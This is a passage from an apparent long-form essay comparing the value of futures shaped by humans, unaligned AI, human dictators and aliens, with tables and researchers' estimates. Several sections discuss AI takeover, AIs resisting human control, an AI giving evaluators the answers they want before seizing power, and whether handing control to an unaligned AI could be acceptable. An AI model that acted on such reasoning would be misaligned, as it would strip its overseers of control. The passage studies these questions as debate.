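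Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagreed with Barnett about where most value would come from. He expects the vast majority to come from agents who are trying to create it, because a computer running minds designed to flourish could produce far more value than the same computer doing economic work. Christiano has made a similar point about an AI that wants certain things to exist and doesn't care that they're conscious. He thinks those things probably wouldn't have enough good experiences to matter much, because nobody would be optimising for that.

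The table shows how much this matters if humans would put 1% of resources to the best use, an unaligned AI would put none to that use, and all other resources have the same value-efficiency in both cases.

| Value-efficiency of all other uses | Value under humans | Value under the AI | AI's future as a share of the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 9% |
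| 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |

If ordinary activity is fairly valuable, it hardly matters whether humans or an AI are in charge. If ordinary activity has a value-efficiency of only 0.001, an AI takeover loses about 91% of the value of the human future, but that value would have been low even without a takeover.

Barnett answered that an AI that selfishly gave itself extremely intense pleasure would do as much good as an altruist who gave the same pleasure to someone else. Greenblatt mainly objected that selfish agents, human or artificial, have no reason to create many other beings. An AI that wanted endless blissful copies of itself would be an exception, but Greenblatt thinks current training methods are more likely to give AIs preferences about what happens in the world than about their own experiences.

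He also argued that selfishness and thoughtlessness lower the value of both futures, so the comparison depends on the altruists who remain. He expects human altruists to become more important because people may live much longer, think for longer and take advice from far more intelligent systems. Their preferences could change more in the next 10 million years than in the last 2,000. Suppose reflective altruists own 10% of resources and everyone else competes for status. If the others mostly want the best land on Earth or the most beautiful stars, the altruists could buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply.

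An unaligned AI could also be altruistic. Barnett expects AI systems to pick up human moral concepts because developers train them largely on human writing, and he thinks they could easily turn out more utilitarian than humans. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, responded with a toy model. Suppose a million value systems are compatible with human moral concepts, and humanity gives equal weight to 1,000 of them, including yours. If humans keep control, your values get a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI draws S of the million at random and weights them equally. It has an S/1,000,000 chance of drawing yours, which would then get a weight of 1/S, so their expected weight is 1/1,000,000 whatever S is.

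Anyone whose values are already represented therefore has a reason to avoid a new draw of values. But the thousandfold difference comes from assuming that the AI's values are drawn at random. Barnett pointed out that each new generation of humans is also a new draw, and that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. If creating good experiences is a simple aim that many kinds of conscious being would come to have, AIs might have it as often as humans. Shah doubted that simplicity is the whole reason some humans are utilitarians. Part of the reason is that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs may well lack one or more of these.

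The disagreement is about whether an AI that had seized power would be as likely as a reflective human to want good lives to exist for their own sake, and whether it would have a similar idea of what makes them good. Greenblatt thinks that even two agents who both maximise good experiences could easily differ a hundredfold in how much value they create by each other's standards, a mild form of value fragility. Barnett is right that total utilitarians can't expect much from humanity as a whole. But on a linear view, a small minority of altruists can create most of the value, and we know humanity has such a minority, while we can only guess whether an unaligned AI would contain anything like it.

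### Deserving concern and being a good successor

In 2018, Christiano distinguished between AIs that deserve moral concern, for example because they can suffer, and AIs that are good successors, meaning that it would be reasonable to let them control the universe. A miserable AI that wanted only paperclips would deserve concern but be a terrible successor. An AI that felt nothing could be an excellent successor if it filled the universe with flourishing beings. Christiano argued that many people confuse the two properties when they feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do.

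Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare AIs to corporations as to children. In his view, optimists imagine AIs as children who will spread through space and make some strange new kind of art, but an automated PepsiCo might instead spread through space maximising profit, or a goal that began as profit. Companies can also design AIs to seem sympathetic, and he worries that people who warned against handing the universe to such an AI would look like moral monsters.

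Too little sympathy is also dangerous. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to treat them well while also avoiding making unaligned systems that threaten humanity.

Christiano's definition of a good successor sets a high standard. An AI qualifies only if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. An AI worth 0.3 would not qualify, even though its future would be far better than extinction.

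He thinks at least some unaligned AIs would pass, mainly because of the golden rule. He wouldn't want the people of Earth to mistreat the people of Alpha Centauri, and we may be in a similar position towards an unaligned AI, holding all the power only because we got here first. He develops the idea in a thought experiment that he himself describes as insane.

1. A civilisation that can't safely build an aligned AI simulates evolution until it produces intelligent beings slightly less advanced than itself.
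2. It tests whether those beings, in its position, would give control to another simulated civilisation instead of risking extinction.
3. If they would, it gives them control of the real world.

If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap homes, and none would have to run the 10% risk of extinction. The test keeps out civilisations that would accept a new world but never give one up. Christiano thinks even a self-interested civilisation might take part, because it could be inside a simulation whose owners are deciding whether to let it out.

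The test would be hard to carry out. One critic pointed out that the simulated beings' decisions would depend on simulations of their own, which the original civilisation couldn't run in full. The original civilisation would therefore have to predict how an alien society would behave. The beings would also have to be selective, since giving control to a civilisation that would pass it on to anyone is no better than choosing a civilisation at random. Christiano replied that the simulators could observe the beings' choices under a huge range of conditions, and could show them faked results instead of running their experiments.

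Another critic asked whether Christiano was counting one intuition twice, first as concern for aliens and then as a strategic reason to cooperate with them. Christiano accepted that if strategy explains the intuition, it is weaker evidence about what we value. Others thought that if we would trust beings with the universe because they are kind, they are already aligned with us in the sense that matters, even if nobody designed them to be.

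A bigger limitation is that the argument doesn't obviously apply to the AIs that companies are building. Christiano says he would find the appeal to reciprocity extremely compelling if an AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do. But a system trained on human text and rewarded for completing tasks has a very different history from ours.

Even if we knew how to build an unaligned AI that was probably a good successor, Christiano would prefer an aligned one, because it would give humans more time to think before making an irreversible choice. Barnett replies that this is an advantage only if humans would choose well. Handing over power after careful thought also has risks. A Forethought essay about letting AIs make the most important moral decisions considers whether the AIs would reflect enough on ethics, and whether the handover would help someone grab power or lock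 in mistakes.

### Takeover by an AI or by a few humans

If an AI doesn't take over, a small group of humans might use AI to do so. Tom Davidson compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

Davidson first compares an average AI with an average human. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish when they could get away with it, and people often still benefit from being selfish. Developers can reward AIs for kindness and honesty far more consistently, and can monitor their actions and even their thinking. Davidson found the models available when he wrote much nicer, more patient and more honest than humans.

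But an average AI or human might never seize power, and the ones that would seize it probably have worse values. Davidson is more uncertain about the values of future AIs than about human values, and this could reverse the ranking. For example, suppose we score agents' values, with higher scores being better. Human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and only agents scoring below -2 seize power. The humans who take over then average about -2.4 and the AIs about -3.6, even though the average AI has better values than the average human.

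Davidson thinks such a model is too simple, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on its respect for laws, property and other people's freedom than on its long-term goals. Training might give an AI good goals but fail to make it accept human control. If failures to instill good goals and acceptance of human control were independent, a takeover would not be evidence about the AI's goals. But whatever caused one failure could easily have caused the other, so Davidson treats a takeover as moderate evidence of bad goals.

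A human who seizes the world is also likely to be worse than average, perhaps narcissistic or callous. Humans may be more likely than AIs to want revenge or enjoy cruelty. They are also less competent, so they might mishandle threats with disastrous results, although someone who followed an AI's advice could avoid this. But many people are ruthless because it helps them get ahead, and a secure world ruler would have less need to mistreat anyone.

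One commenter in the online discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed with Davidson. The commenter recalled that the question had been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and that they and various others had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The comparison is close enough that the answer may depend on which humans and which AI take over. A vengeful dictator could easily be worse than an AI with dull goals, but a selfish dictator who let other people keep most of the galaxies could be much better.

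### What current models prefer

Davidson's comparison relies partly on how pleasant today's models are, but he gives a reason this may not last. Developers may train future systems mostly on tasks like software engineering and AI research, with automatic rewards for success. This could give the systems a strong desire to solve difficult problems, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI with these drives might use the universe for something with almost no value to humans. Davidson still expects such a system to retain some concern for people and create a lot of value, because developers would also train it to be helpful and honest.

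*Foom & Doom 2* is less hopeful. It accepts that the apparent niceness of Anthropic's model Claude is some evidence about current language models, but argues that future AIs will be different. One reason it gives is that learning to predict human text is safer than reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

Researchers could measure a model's preferences by offering it many pairs of outcomes and checking whether its choices are consistent. Consistent choices would show that it had stable tendencies in the situations they tested. But if it preferred saving a stranger's life to receiving a million dollars, that might be because it cared about strangers, because training had rewarded such answers, or because it was playing a character who would choose that. All three explanations predict the same choice today, but how the model would use a galaxy could depend heavily on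 which one is true.

A reflective goal is what an agent would still want after learning much more and thinking about its reasons for a long time. A model that prefers to save a stranger could have almost any plausible reflective goal. To predict whether it would fill a galaxy with happy minds, we would need to know how it would extend its present habits to choices unlike any in its training, and whether it would keep those habits once it could change itself. Similarly, even if the "pain axis" reported in some models does drive their behaviour, it shows at most what they avoid now, not whether they would spare other minds from pain.

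Surveys of humans don't reveal reflective goals either, but an AI planning to seize power would have a special reason to give the answers its developers wanted. AIs' answers would therefore be least informative in this case, which is the one we most need to understand.

### Guesses about how much value survives

Greenblatt guessed that AIs that took over would use cosmic resources 10–30% as well as humans would. In the same exchange, Barnett estimated that unaligned AI built immediately would achieve 15% of the value of aligned AI built immediately. These similar figures measure different things, because Barnett's reflects a personal outlook that gives a lot of weight to people alive now and their communities, most of which will be gone in a century. That is why he put aligned AI built in 100 years at only 50%, and unaligned AI built then at 25%.

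In 2018, Christiano guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms could recover about a quarter of the expected value that we would lose by building unaligned AI, but said that more thought could move his estimate to 0% or above 90%. Others are more pessimistic. Maxime Riche considers releasing a misaligned AI strongly negative. Another contributor suggested that AIs that kept humans alive and happy but cared directly about nothing else we value might achieve only a millionth of the value that aligned AIs would.

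These are all personal guesses. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one working day on the question, and that people whose judgement he would trust had probably spent less than three years on it in total. His estimate compares the AI's future with the future under human control, not with the best possible future. If the human future would have scored 0.01, an AI that did 10–30% as well would score between 0.001 and 0.003. The AI's future would be mostly great only if humans would have used the resources extremely well, or if the AI did much better than he expects.

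### If the AI lets humans live

An AI could take nearly everything and still leave humanity very rich. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of future resources would easily be enough to let everyone live as long as they liked and to maintain some continuity of human civilisation. If the affectable universe contains 10^22 stars, a trillionth of them is ten billion.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that advanced AIs would have little reason to make surviving humans' lives bad. Farm animals suffer because farmers profit from what harms them, but a superintelligent AI would have no such use for humans. It could keep them safe using very few resources, though it would still need some reason to do so. One participant in these debates put the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about one in three.

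An AI that cared slightly about humans might use a fixed amount of resources to keep them alive, rather than give them a small percentage of the universe. The more resources the AI had, the smaller a fraction that amount would be. Humans might then live long and comfortable lives but have no say in what happened to the other galaxies, a position one critic compares to that of zoo animals.

Whether the AI spares us matters enormously to people who mainly want humanity to continue. If it does, they may lose little, unless they also want humans to govern themselves. For a linear total utilitarian, leaving humanity ten billion stars out of 10^22 makes almost no difference, and the outcome depends on what the AI does with the rest. Given a choice between a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe and a 10% chance of controlling 90% of it, the utilitarian would take the second, which gives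 about nine times as much control in expectation. People who mainly want humanity to continue would take the first, because it almost guarantees humanity a future.

Barnett rejects the view that the human species matters apart from its members, because that view favours some beings for their species. He is more sympathetic to people who care mostly about those alive today. They have a strong reason to want aligned AI but may not want to wait for it, since it could make people alive today far richer and help them live much longer. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones in which people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the wealth that AI could bring. That result assumes that extra wealth stays valuable as people get richer. If its value falls faster, people in the model would be far more cautious, unless AI also greatly reduces their risk of dying from other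 causes.

Suffering-focused views can rank these futures in almost the opposite order to a linear total view. On these views, a universe of lifeless paperclips is nearly ideal, while a human future could be worse than nothing if even a small share of its experiences were suffering.

But unaligned AI isn't necessarily the safer choice for people with these views. Humans evolved to feel empathy for one another, and Sotala and Gloor point out that a single AI with no rivals might have no comparable reason to care what other minds feel. If pain were the most efficient way to control its workers, it could create far more suffering than humans would tolerate. Davidson thinks an AI is less likely than a human dictator to make people suffer out of spite, though. So someone who wants to minimise suffering has to compare human cruelty and carelessness with an AI's indifference, and nobody has good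 estimates of either.

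## What are resources worth under an alien civilisation?

Aliens may settle a galaxy that humans never reach. If humans take a galaxy that aliens would otherwise have settled, the good they do is the value of their own use minus the value of the aliens' use. Value-efficiency doesn't capture this, because it compares a use only with leaving the resources alone.

Let h be the value-efficiency of human use, a the value-efficiency of alien use, and p the chance that aliens would have taken the galaxy if humans hadn't. The net value of human settlement, per galaxy, is

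h - p × a

Suppose that human use averages 0.01 and p is 0.84. If aliens would use the galaxy almost as well, with an average of 0.008, the net value of human settlement is 0.01 - 0.84 × 0.008, or about 0.0033. That is about a third of its value in an otherwise empty universe. If alien use averages -0.005 instead, the net value rises to 0.0142, because human settlement also prevents some harm.

| Chance that aliens would have taken the galaxy (p) | Net value if a = 0.008 | Net value if a = -0.005 |
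|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.64 | 0.0049 | 0.0132 |
| 0.84 | 0.0033 | 0.0142 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0150 |

If human and alien uses are equally good, the net value is (1 - p)h, and human survival matters much less than it otherwise would. With h and a both at 0.01 and p at 0.84, a human civilisation that survives and settles a galaxy adds 0.0016. Doubling the value-efficiency of a civilisation that was going to survive anyway adds 0.01, which is about six times as much and doesn't depend on p. Riche (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, suggests that people who care mainly about the long-term future might give much lower priority to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and concentrate on the values of whatever civilisation we send into space. This wouldn't affect the case for protecting people alive today.

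The formula assumes that value is linear and that the two civilisations don't affect each other, although they might trade or fight if they met. It also leaves out delay, which probably matters little. A star like the Sun burns for about ten billion years, so if aliens arrived half a billion years later than humans, they would miss about 5% of its output.

### Would aliens take the same galaxies?

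*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021) distinguishes loud aliens, who expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, from quiet aliens, who lack at least one of these traits. Its argument starts from the fact that humans appeared early in the universe's history. If life must pass through n very unlikely steps to produce a technological species, the chance that a planet has produced one grows with the nth power of time. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce one. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, and the universe is only 13.8 billion years old, so we would expect most technological species to appear long after today.

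Loud aliens would explain why we are here so soon. They fill the universe early, and a species like ours can arise only where they haven't yet arrived. The model has three parameters, one for how fast loud aliens expand and two for when they appear. Hanson and colleagues think they can estimate each to within about a factor of four, and calculate that loud aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. In the model, civilisations expand until they run into one another, so neighbours would eventually take nearly every galaxy that humans left empty, which implies a p close to 1. But the argument depends on our being early. If planets around small stars can't support advanced life, most of the trillions of years those stars last are irrelevant, and our date needs much less explaining.

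Lukas Finnveden reached a high figure in 2019 by a different method. He used the self-indication assumption, a theory of how to reason from one's own existence. It favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist, and so favours a universe full of civilisations. But we see no aliens, which limits how common they can be. Finnveden concluded that, in expectation, other civilisations will already have settled 95% of the reachable universe when ours arrives. They would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5% if we didn't. So p is about 0.7 for the galaxies humans could claim, and only about 1.5% of the reachable universe would stay empty without human settlement.

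In *Other civilizations would recover 84+% of our cosmic resources*, Riche gives a best guess of at least 84% and a conservative estimate of 64%. If human and alien uses are equally good, human settlement is worth between 16% and 36% of what it would be worth in an empty universe, and Finnveden's figure falls within that range. However, Riche's and Finnveden's estimates aren't independent, since both draw on unusual theories of decision-making as well as on astronomy. Riche assumes some form of evidential decision theory, under which you should consider what your choice tells you about the choices of your exact copies elsewhere.

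Decision theory matters here because humans can settle far more galaxies if aliens are rare. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely. On the first, we are alone and can settle 20 billion galaxies, and p is 0. On the second, a thousand civilisations share the same galaxies, so we get only 20 million, and p is 0.95. Nearly all the galaxies our choices could affect are in the first case, so the average p, weighted by galaxies, is only about 0.001. But if the universe is large enough to contain copies of us, the crowded hypothesis implies about a thousand times as many copies. Someone who counts the copies' choices along with their own will consider the stakes equally large on both hypotheses, which raises the average p to 0.475.

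The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* also tests several theories of how to reason from our own existence. According to the researcher Jim Buhler, both this work and Hanson's imply that aliens will eventually settle our part of the universe if humanity doesn't. MacAskill has said that one could reasonably put the chance of this at 90%, and also put the chance that another technological species would evolve on Earth if humans died out at 90%.

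Ord, in reply to MacAskill, thought it more likely than not that we are alone in the affectable universe, which would put p below about a half. The expected number of alien civilisations could still be large. If there is a 10% chance of 10,000 other civilisations and a 90% chance of none, the expected number is 1,000, but we are probably alone. Such a lopsided distribution is reasonable because we know so little about how life begins, and it would make the estimates of 64–84% much too high for anyone who doesn't count their copies.

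The empty sky may also be weaker evidence against alien expansion than it seems. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that civilisations that visibly reshape whole galaxies are rare or absent, but argues that machines could have spread without our noticing. This would raise the chance that aliens reach a galaxy more than the chance that they use up its resources, because machines that leave nearly all the starlight untouched leave nearly all the energy available to others.

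### Would aliens use them as well as humans?

Riche starts by assuming that we know nothing about how human ancestry affects a civilisation's use of resources, which would make human and alien uses roughly equal in expected value. Humans are also likely to be biased in their own favour. But we do know that our idea of a good outcome came from humans, which might be a reason to expect other humans to come closer to it than aliens would.

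Aliens who evolved by natural selection would have a history similar to ours in some ways. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riche quotes, finds it plausible that they would care about spreading sentient life roughly as much as we do, which would risk creating suffering. Whether they would also care about strangers' suffering depends on where human altruism came from. If it is a by-product of cooperation and rational reflection, many intelligent species should develop it. If it depends on peculiarities of a few human cultures, most may not. However, those cultures could have resulted from economic conditions that aliens would also experience.

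Tomasik expects a random species to be less compassionate than humans. We value compassion highly, so a species picked at random will probably value something else more. Bonobos might have done better in our place, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have done much worse. Knutsson objected that any species able to settle space would have had to learn to cooperate. Tomasik replied that such a species could keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to a group that felt nothing for outsiders. Human history doesn't settle this, since we have both widened our moral concern and built factory farms. We also have no other technological species for comparison.

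The aliens who settle distant galaxies won't be typical aliens either. If 90 of 100 civilisations are content with their home planets and ten want every galaxy they can get, the ten will take nearly everything. Buhler argues that this selects for values that favour expansion, and the same selection may occur within each civilisation, where the factions most eager to expand claim the most territory. Riche's *The convergent path to the stars* describes a series of races, evolutionary pressures and filters that should narrow the range of values among those who shape space-faring civilisations.

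Such selection probably makes a more like h, because the humans who settle space will have passed through it too. Comparing expansionist aliens with the average person alive today is therefore a mistake. But the selection doesn't show that either civilisation will use its resources well, since altruists need galaxies as much as shrine builders do. In any species, those who think most of space should be left empty are likely to lose influence.

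If humans and aliens converged on the same moral views and acted on them, h and a would be close. If moral views depend on brains and cultures, humans have a reason to favour human settlement. Finnveden makes this point about antirealism, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that what we would want after reflection probably overlaps more with what our descendants would want than with what aliens would want. An alien could use the same argument to favour aliens. If there are objective moral truths, belonging to a species is no evidence that the species has found them.

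As in the comparison with unaligned AI, a small minority of altruists could make h much larger than a. If humans put 1% of their resources to the best use, aliens put none, and all other uses have a value-efficiency of 0.001, then h is about 0.011 and a is 0.001. Even with p at 0.84, human settlement keeps 92% of the value it would have in an empty universe. If aliens also put 1% to the best use, human settlement keeps 16%.

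### Humans, aliens and unaligned AI compared

Soares (2022), who works on AI alignment, ranks four kinds of future in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*. From best to worst, they are shaped by humans with the help of a friendly superintelligence, humans who never build one, a random alien species that has its own, and an AI that humans built but failed to align. Soares expects value to fall by a large factor at each step.

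Rob Bensinger asked Soares to sort these futures into categories. A strong utopia achieves at least 95% of the potential value. A weak utopia achieves less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations. A "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. The "meh" categories are no worse than an empty universe, while a weak dystopia is worse than one. A strong dystopia is about as bad as physics allows, and Soares gave it almost no chance in any scenario.

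The first column below assumes that humans never build superintelligence and that nobody disturbs them. The second allows for interference from the rest of the universe. Soares gives these humans a 20% chance of keeping control, a 50% chance of being overpowered by aliens, and a 30% chance of being overpowered by an AI that aliens failed to align. The last column leaves out the 20% of cases where humans keep control, and is approximate because the published odds were rounded.

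| Outcome | Humans, left alone | Humans, but others may take over | Aliens or their unaligned AI (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% | under 1% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% | 2% |
| Pretty good | 3% | 21% | 26% |
| Meh, with consciousness | 7% | 15% | 17% |
| Meh, without consciousness | 7% | 42% | 51% |
| Weak dystopia | 1% | 3% | 3% |

By these figures, a is positive on average but much lower than h. Soares calls the figures off-the-cuff guesses, and they depend heavily on whether aliens are conscious. He gives odds of only 1:2 or 1:3 that many advanced alien species are sentient. He guesses that the most common kind of alien is an "unconscious brother", from a species with a rich history and a strange culture but no experiences. He thinks humans might, on reflection, strongly prefer a universe of such creatures to an empty one, although the two are equally worthless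 if only experience matters. One reader suggested a trade: aliens who don't care about consciousness might agree to add it to their computations in return for an equally trivial change to ours.

Soares expects unaligned AI to do worse than aliens. In his view, evolution rewards creatures for leaving descendants, which can produce love of offspring and other aims we would recognise, whereas developers reward AI systems for being capable. If he is right, an unaligned AI that does no harm itself can still make the future worse by reaching galaxies before aliens do. If value-efficiency is 0.0001 for the AI and 0.005 for aliens, and p is 0.84, the AI's expansion has a net value of about -0.004 per galaxy. Riche proposes giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, which developers could remove once the systems reliably accepted correction.

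One respondent disagreed with Soares's confidence that an unaligned AI would produce a universe without consciousness, giving that outcome a 60% chance, a "meh" outcome with consciousness 10% and a weak dystopia 30%. Developers train AIs on aims that involve humans, such as predicting what people will write, and an AI pursuing a distorted version of such an aim might create minds that suffer. Another participant replied that far more unconscious arrangements than conscious ones would satisfy a distorted aim. That is true, but it is little evidence of which arrangements training would lead an AI to prefer.

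Soares also suspects that meeting aliens would make the future better, even though humans would control less of the universe. A reader objected that humans with the whole universe could simulate evolution, befriend whatever species emerged and give it a share. This would give them every benefit of company and let them choose better neighbours than aliens who would kill them given the chance. The objection seems right about friendship and variety. It is weaker on fairness, which Soares also mentions, because aliens who already exist, unlike beings we haven't created, may have a claim to some galaxies.

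### When suffering matters most

On a suffering-focused view, human settlement is an improvement only if it prevents more suffering than it causes. Aliens would therefore have to cause more than 1/p times as much suffering per galaxy as humans would, which is about 1.2 times as much if p is 0.84 and 1.6 times if p is 0.64. Suppose humans would cause one unit of suffering per galaxy and p is 0.84. If aliens would cause five units per galaxy, human settlement prevents a net 3.2 units per galaxy on average. If aliens would cause half a unit, it adds 0.58. Settling a galaxy that nobody else would have settled adds the full unit.

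What resources are worth under an alien civilisation depends on more than how compassionate the aliens are. Tomasik thinks humans may be kinder than a random alien species, but that computations modelled on human minds might also contain more of what we count as suffering. DiGiovanni accepts that agents with values unrelated to ours would tend to create less harm as well as less good, but thinks suffering may be simple enough to arise anyway. Two expanding civilisations could also fight over the same region, and Tomasik worries that more competition might be dangerous.

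In *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox*, which asks why we see no aliens, Tomasik finds it very plausible that life rarely begins or rarely becomes intelligent. The leading theories of how to reason from our own existence count against this explanation, but if it is true, people trying to reduce suffering could have a lot of influence. Human expansion would then displace no aliens, so any suffering it spread would add to the total. DiGiovanni thinks our uncertainty about aliens is a reason to work on the quality of future lives instead of trying to make human extinction more or less likely. Reducing suffering in a galaxy that humans settle does the same amount of good regardless of who would otherwise have settled it.

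## Can the same resources serve several value systems at once?

Two groups with different values can sometimes both get most of what they want from the same galaxy. Suppose one group cares only about bliss and the other cares mainly about wisdom. Without a deal, the first group might create blissful beings who understand nothing, and the second might create wise beings who feel no joy. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two groups could agree to create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Such beings would be a hybrid good, meaning one use of resources that scores well on several value systems.

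MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully, even if the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. (*Stratified Utopia* uses a similar phrase for values that want different resources, such as nearby and distant ones. People with those values can divide the resources between them and don't need a hybrid.)

### How good a hybrid has to be

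Suppose that both groups value resources linearly, that each controls half of them, and that each considers the other's favourite use worthless. Without a deal, each group achieves half of its maximum. If they put everything into a hybrid that achieves a fraction c of the maximum by both groups' standards, they gain only if c is above 0.5, and even a perfect hybrid only doubles what each group gets. The threshold is higher if the groups already place some value on each other's galaxies. For example, if the bliss-lovers rate a galaxy of joyless sages at 0.3, they achieve 0.65 without a deal, so they gain only if c is above 0.65.

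A group with 99% of resources already achieves 0.99, so it will agree to use the hybrid everywhere only if the hybrid's score by its standards, c, is more than 0.99. But the groups could use the hybrid in some places and let the majority do as it likes in the rest. If a fraction f of all resources goes to the hybrid, the majority achieves (1 - f) + fc. It loses nothing as long as f is at most 0.01/(1 - c). The last column of the table shows what the minority achieves at that limit, where it gets all the gains from the deal.

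| Hybrid's score on both views (c) | What each of two equal groups achieves | Most resources a 99% majority could put into the hybrid without losing | Most a 1% minority could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 (no gain) | 2% | 0.01 (no gain) |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 |

A small minority can therefore achieve many times as much, but only if the hybrid is nearly ideal for the majority. Everyone could gain a hundredfold only if there were at least a hundred groups and a hybrid nearly ideal for all of them. Forethought doesn't expect such a hybrid to exist in most cases.

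### What makes a good hybrid possible

A hybrid can beat a simple split if the two aims can share some of the resources they need. Suppose every mind needs eight units of resources for basic machinery, and bliss and wisdom each take one more. A mind with only one of these qualities needs nine units and a mind with both needs ten, so a galaxy can hold 90% as many minds with both. Both groups would score this hybrid at 0.9. If minds needed no basic machinery, a mind with both qualities would need twice the resources of a mind with one. The hybrid would then score 0.5, the same as a simple split.

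Groups may also care most about different features of the same thing. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a struggle for control of the future between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end wild-animal suffering. If each side has an even chance of winning, and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, its expected value is 50. But the ecologists may care more about large animals and species diversity than about termite numbers, and some might accept lifelike robotic animals that don't suffer. A compromise that used these differences might be worth 60 to each side.

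Not everyone would take such a deal. Someone who thought the value of a happy brain grew with the square of its size would get a quarter of the maximum value from half of all matter, but half of the maximum, in expectation, from a 50% chance of controlling all of it. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Some aims have no overlap. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Neither can help the other without giving up an equal amount of what they themselves want. Oesterheld expects such complete conflicts to be rare, and points out that the citizens of one society can be both happy and virtuous.

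MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about linear views with highly specific ideals. One mind can have both ordinary bliss and ordinary wisdom. But the most efficient source of bliss might be a tiny circuit with no capacity for thought, and the most efficient source of wisdom might be a vast intellect that feels nothing. If neither ideal includes any of the machinery the other needs, the groups save no resources by building a hybrid. Hybrids are therefore likely to work worst when owners have cosmic ambitions and know exactly what they want, which is also when hybrids would be most useful.

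*Fat tails discourage compromise* gives a statistical version of this worry. Suppose we score many options on two measures and discard any option that another beats on both. If the scores follow a normal distribution, many of the remaining options do fairly well on both measures. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a fat tail, the remaining options tend to excel on one measure and do poorly on the other. So if value per unit of resources has a fat tail, as MacAskill and Moorhouse believe, good hybrids may be scarce. But engineers could design a hybrid deliberately instead of picking from random options, and if it needs some of the same resources for both purposes, it might be much better than the statistics suggest.

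Similar views can be harder to combine than different ones. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie could probably make a deal with Claudia, perhaps by holding services in an unspoilt forest. She has less to gain from a deal with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best may have the same problem.

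### Goods that everyone values a little

Annie and Bob might do better to look for something else they both want. A consensus good is something that many agents value at least a little, whoever produces it, even if it is no one's first choice.

The million galaxy owners, who value their own self-sims a thousand times as much as happy, flourishing people, could make this kind of deal. If a galaxy of their own self-sims is worth 1 to each owner, each gets 1 without a deal. If they all create flourishing people instead, each gets 0.001 from each of the million galaxies, or 1,000 in total. Each owner is then a thousand times better off by their own standards, even though their own galaxy contains something they value less.

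Each owner's gain from the deal is the number of owners divided by how many times more they value their own project than the shared one. If they value their own 1,000 times more, a deal among 1,000 owners would only break even, and a deal among 100 would leave each with a tenth of what they had. The owners must also share some values to make a deal, though they wouldn't need one if they shared them all.

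Forethought calls goods like this moral public goods, and traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman. In 1962, Friedman wrote that poverty relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it, so people might be willing to contribute only if everyone else did. Christiano gave the idea its name in *Moral public goods*, which describes a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants together as much as about themselves. Welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

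No noble will donate alone. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so they value a dollar given away only 1% as much as a dollar kept. If all thousand nobles give a dollar, however, each noble values the combined donation ten times as much as the dollar they gave up. If a tax on the nobles went to the peasants in equal shares and didn't reduce anyone's earnings, every noble would prefer a rate of about 45%.

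Forethought's second example has 10 billion people and $100 trillion. As in the earlier example of people with $10,000 each, x dollars of basics are worth √x and each dollar of self-sims is worth 0.025. Each dollar that anyone spends on the shared good is worth 5 × 10^-12 to each person, one five-billionth as much as a dollar of their own self-sims.

| Who decides | Basics | Self-sims | Shared good |
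|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | The remaining $100 trillion or so | $0 |
| 10 billion people, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

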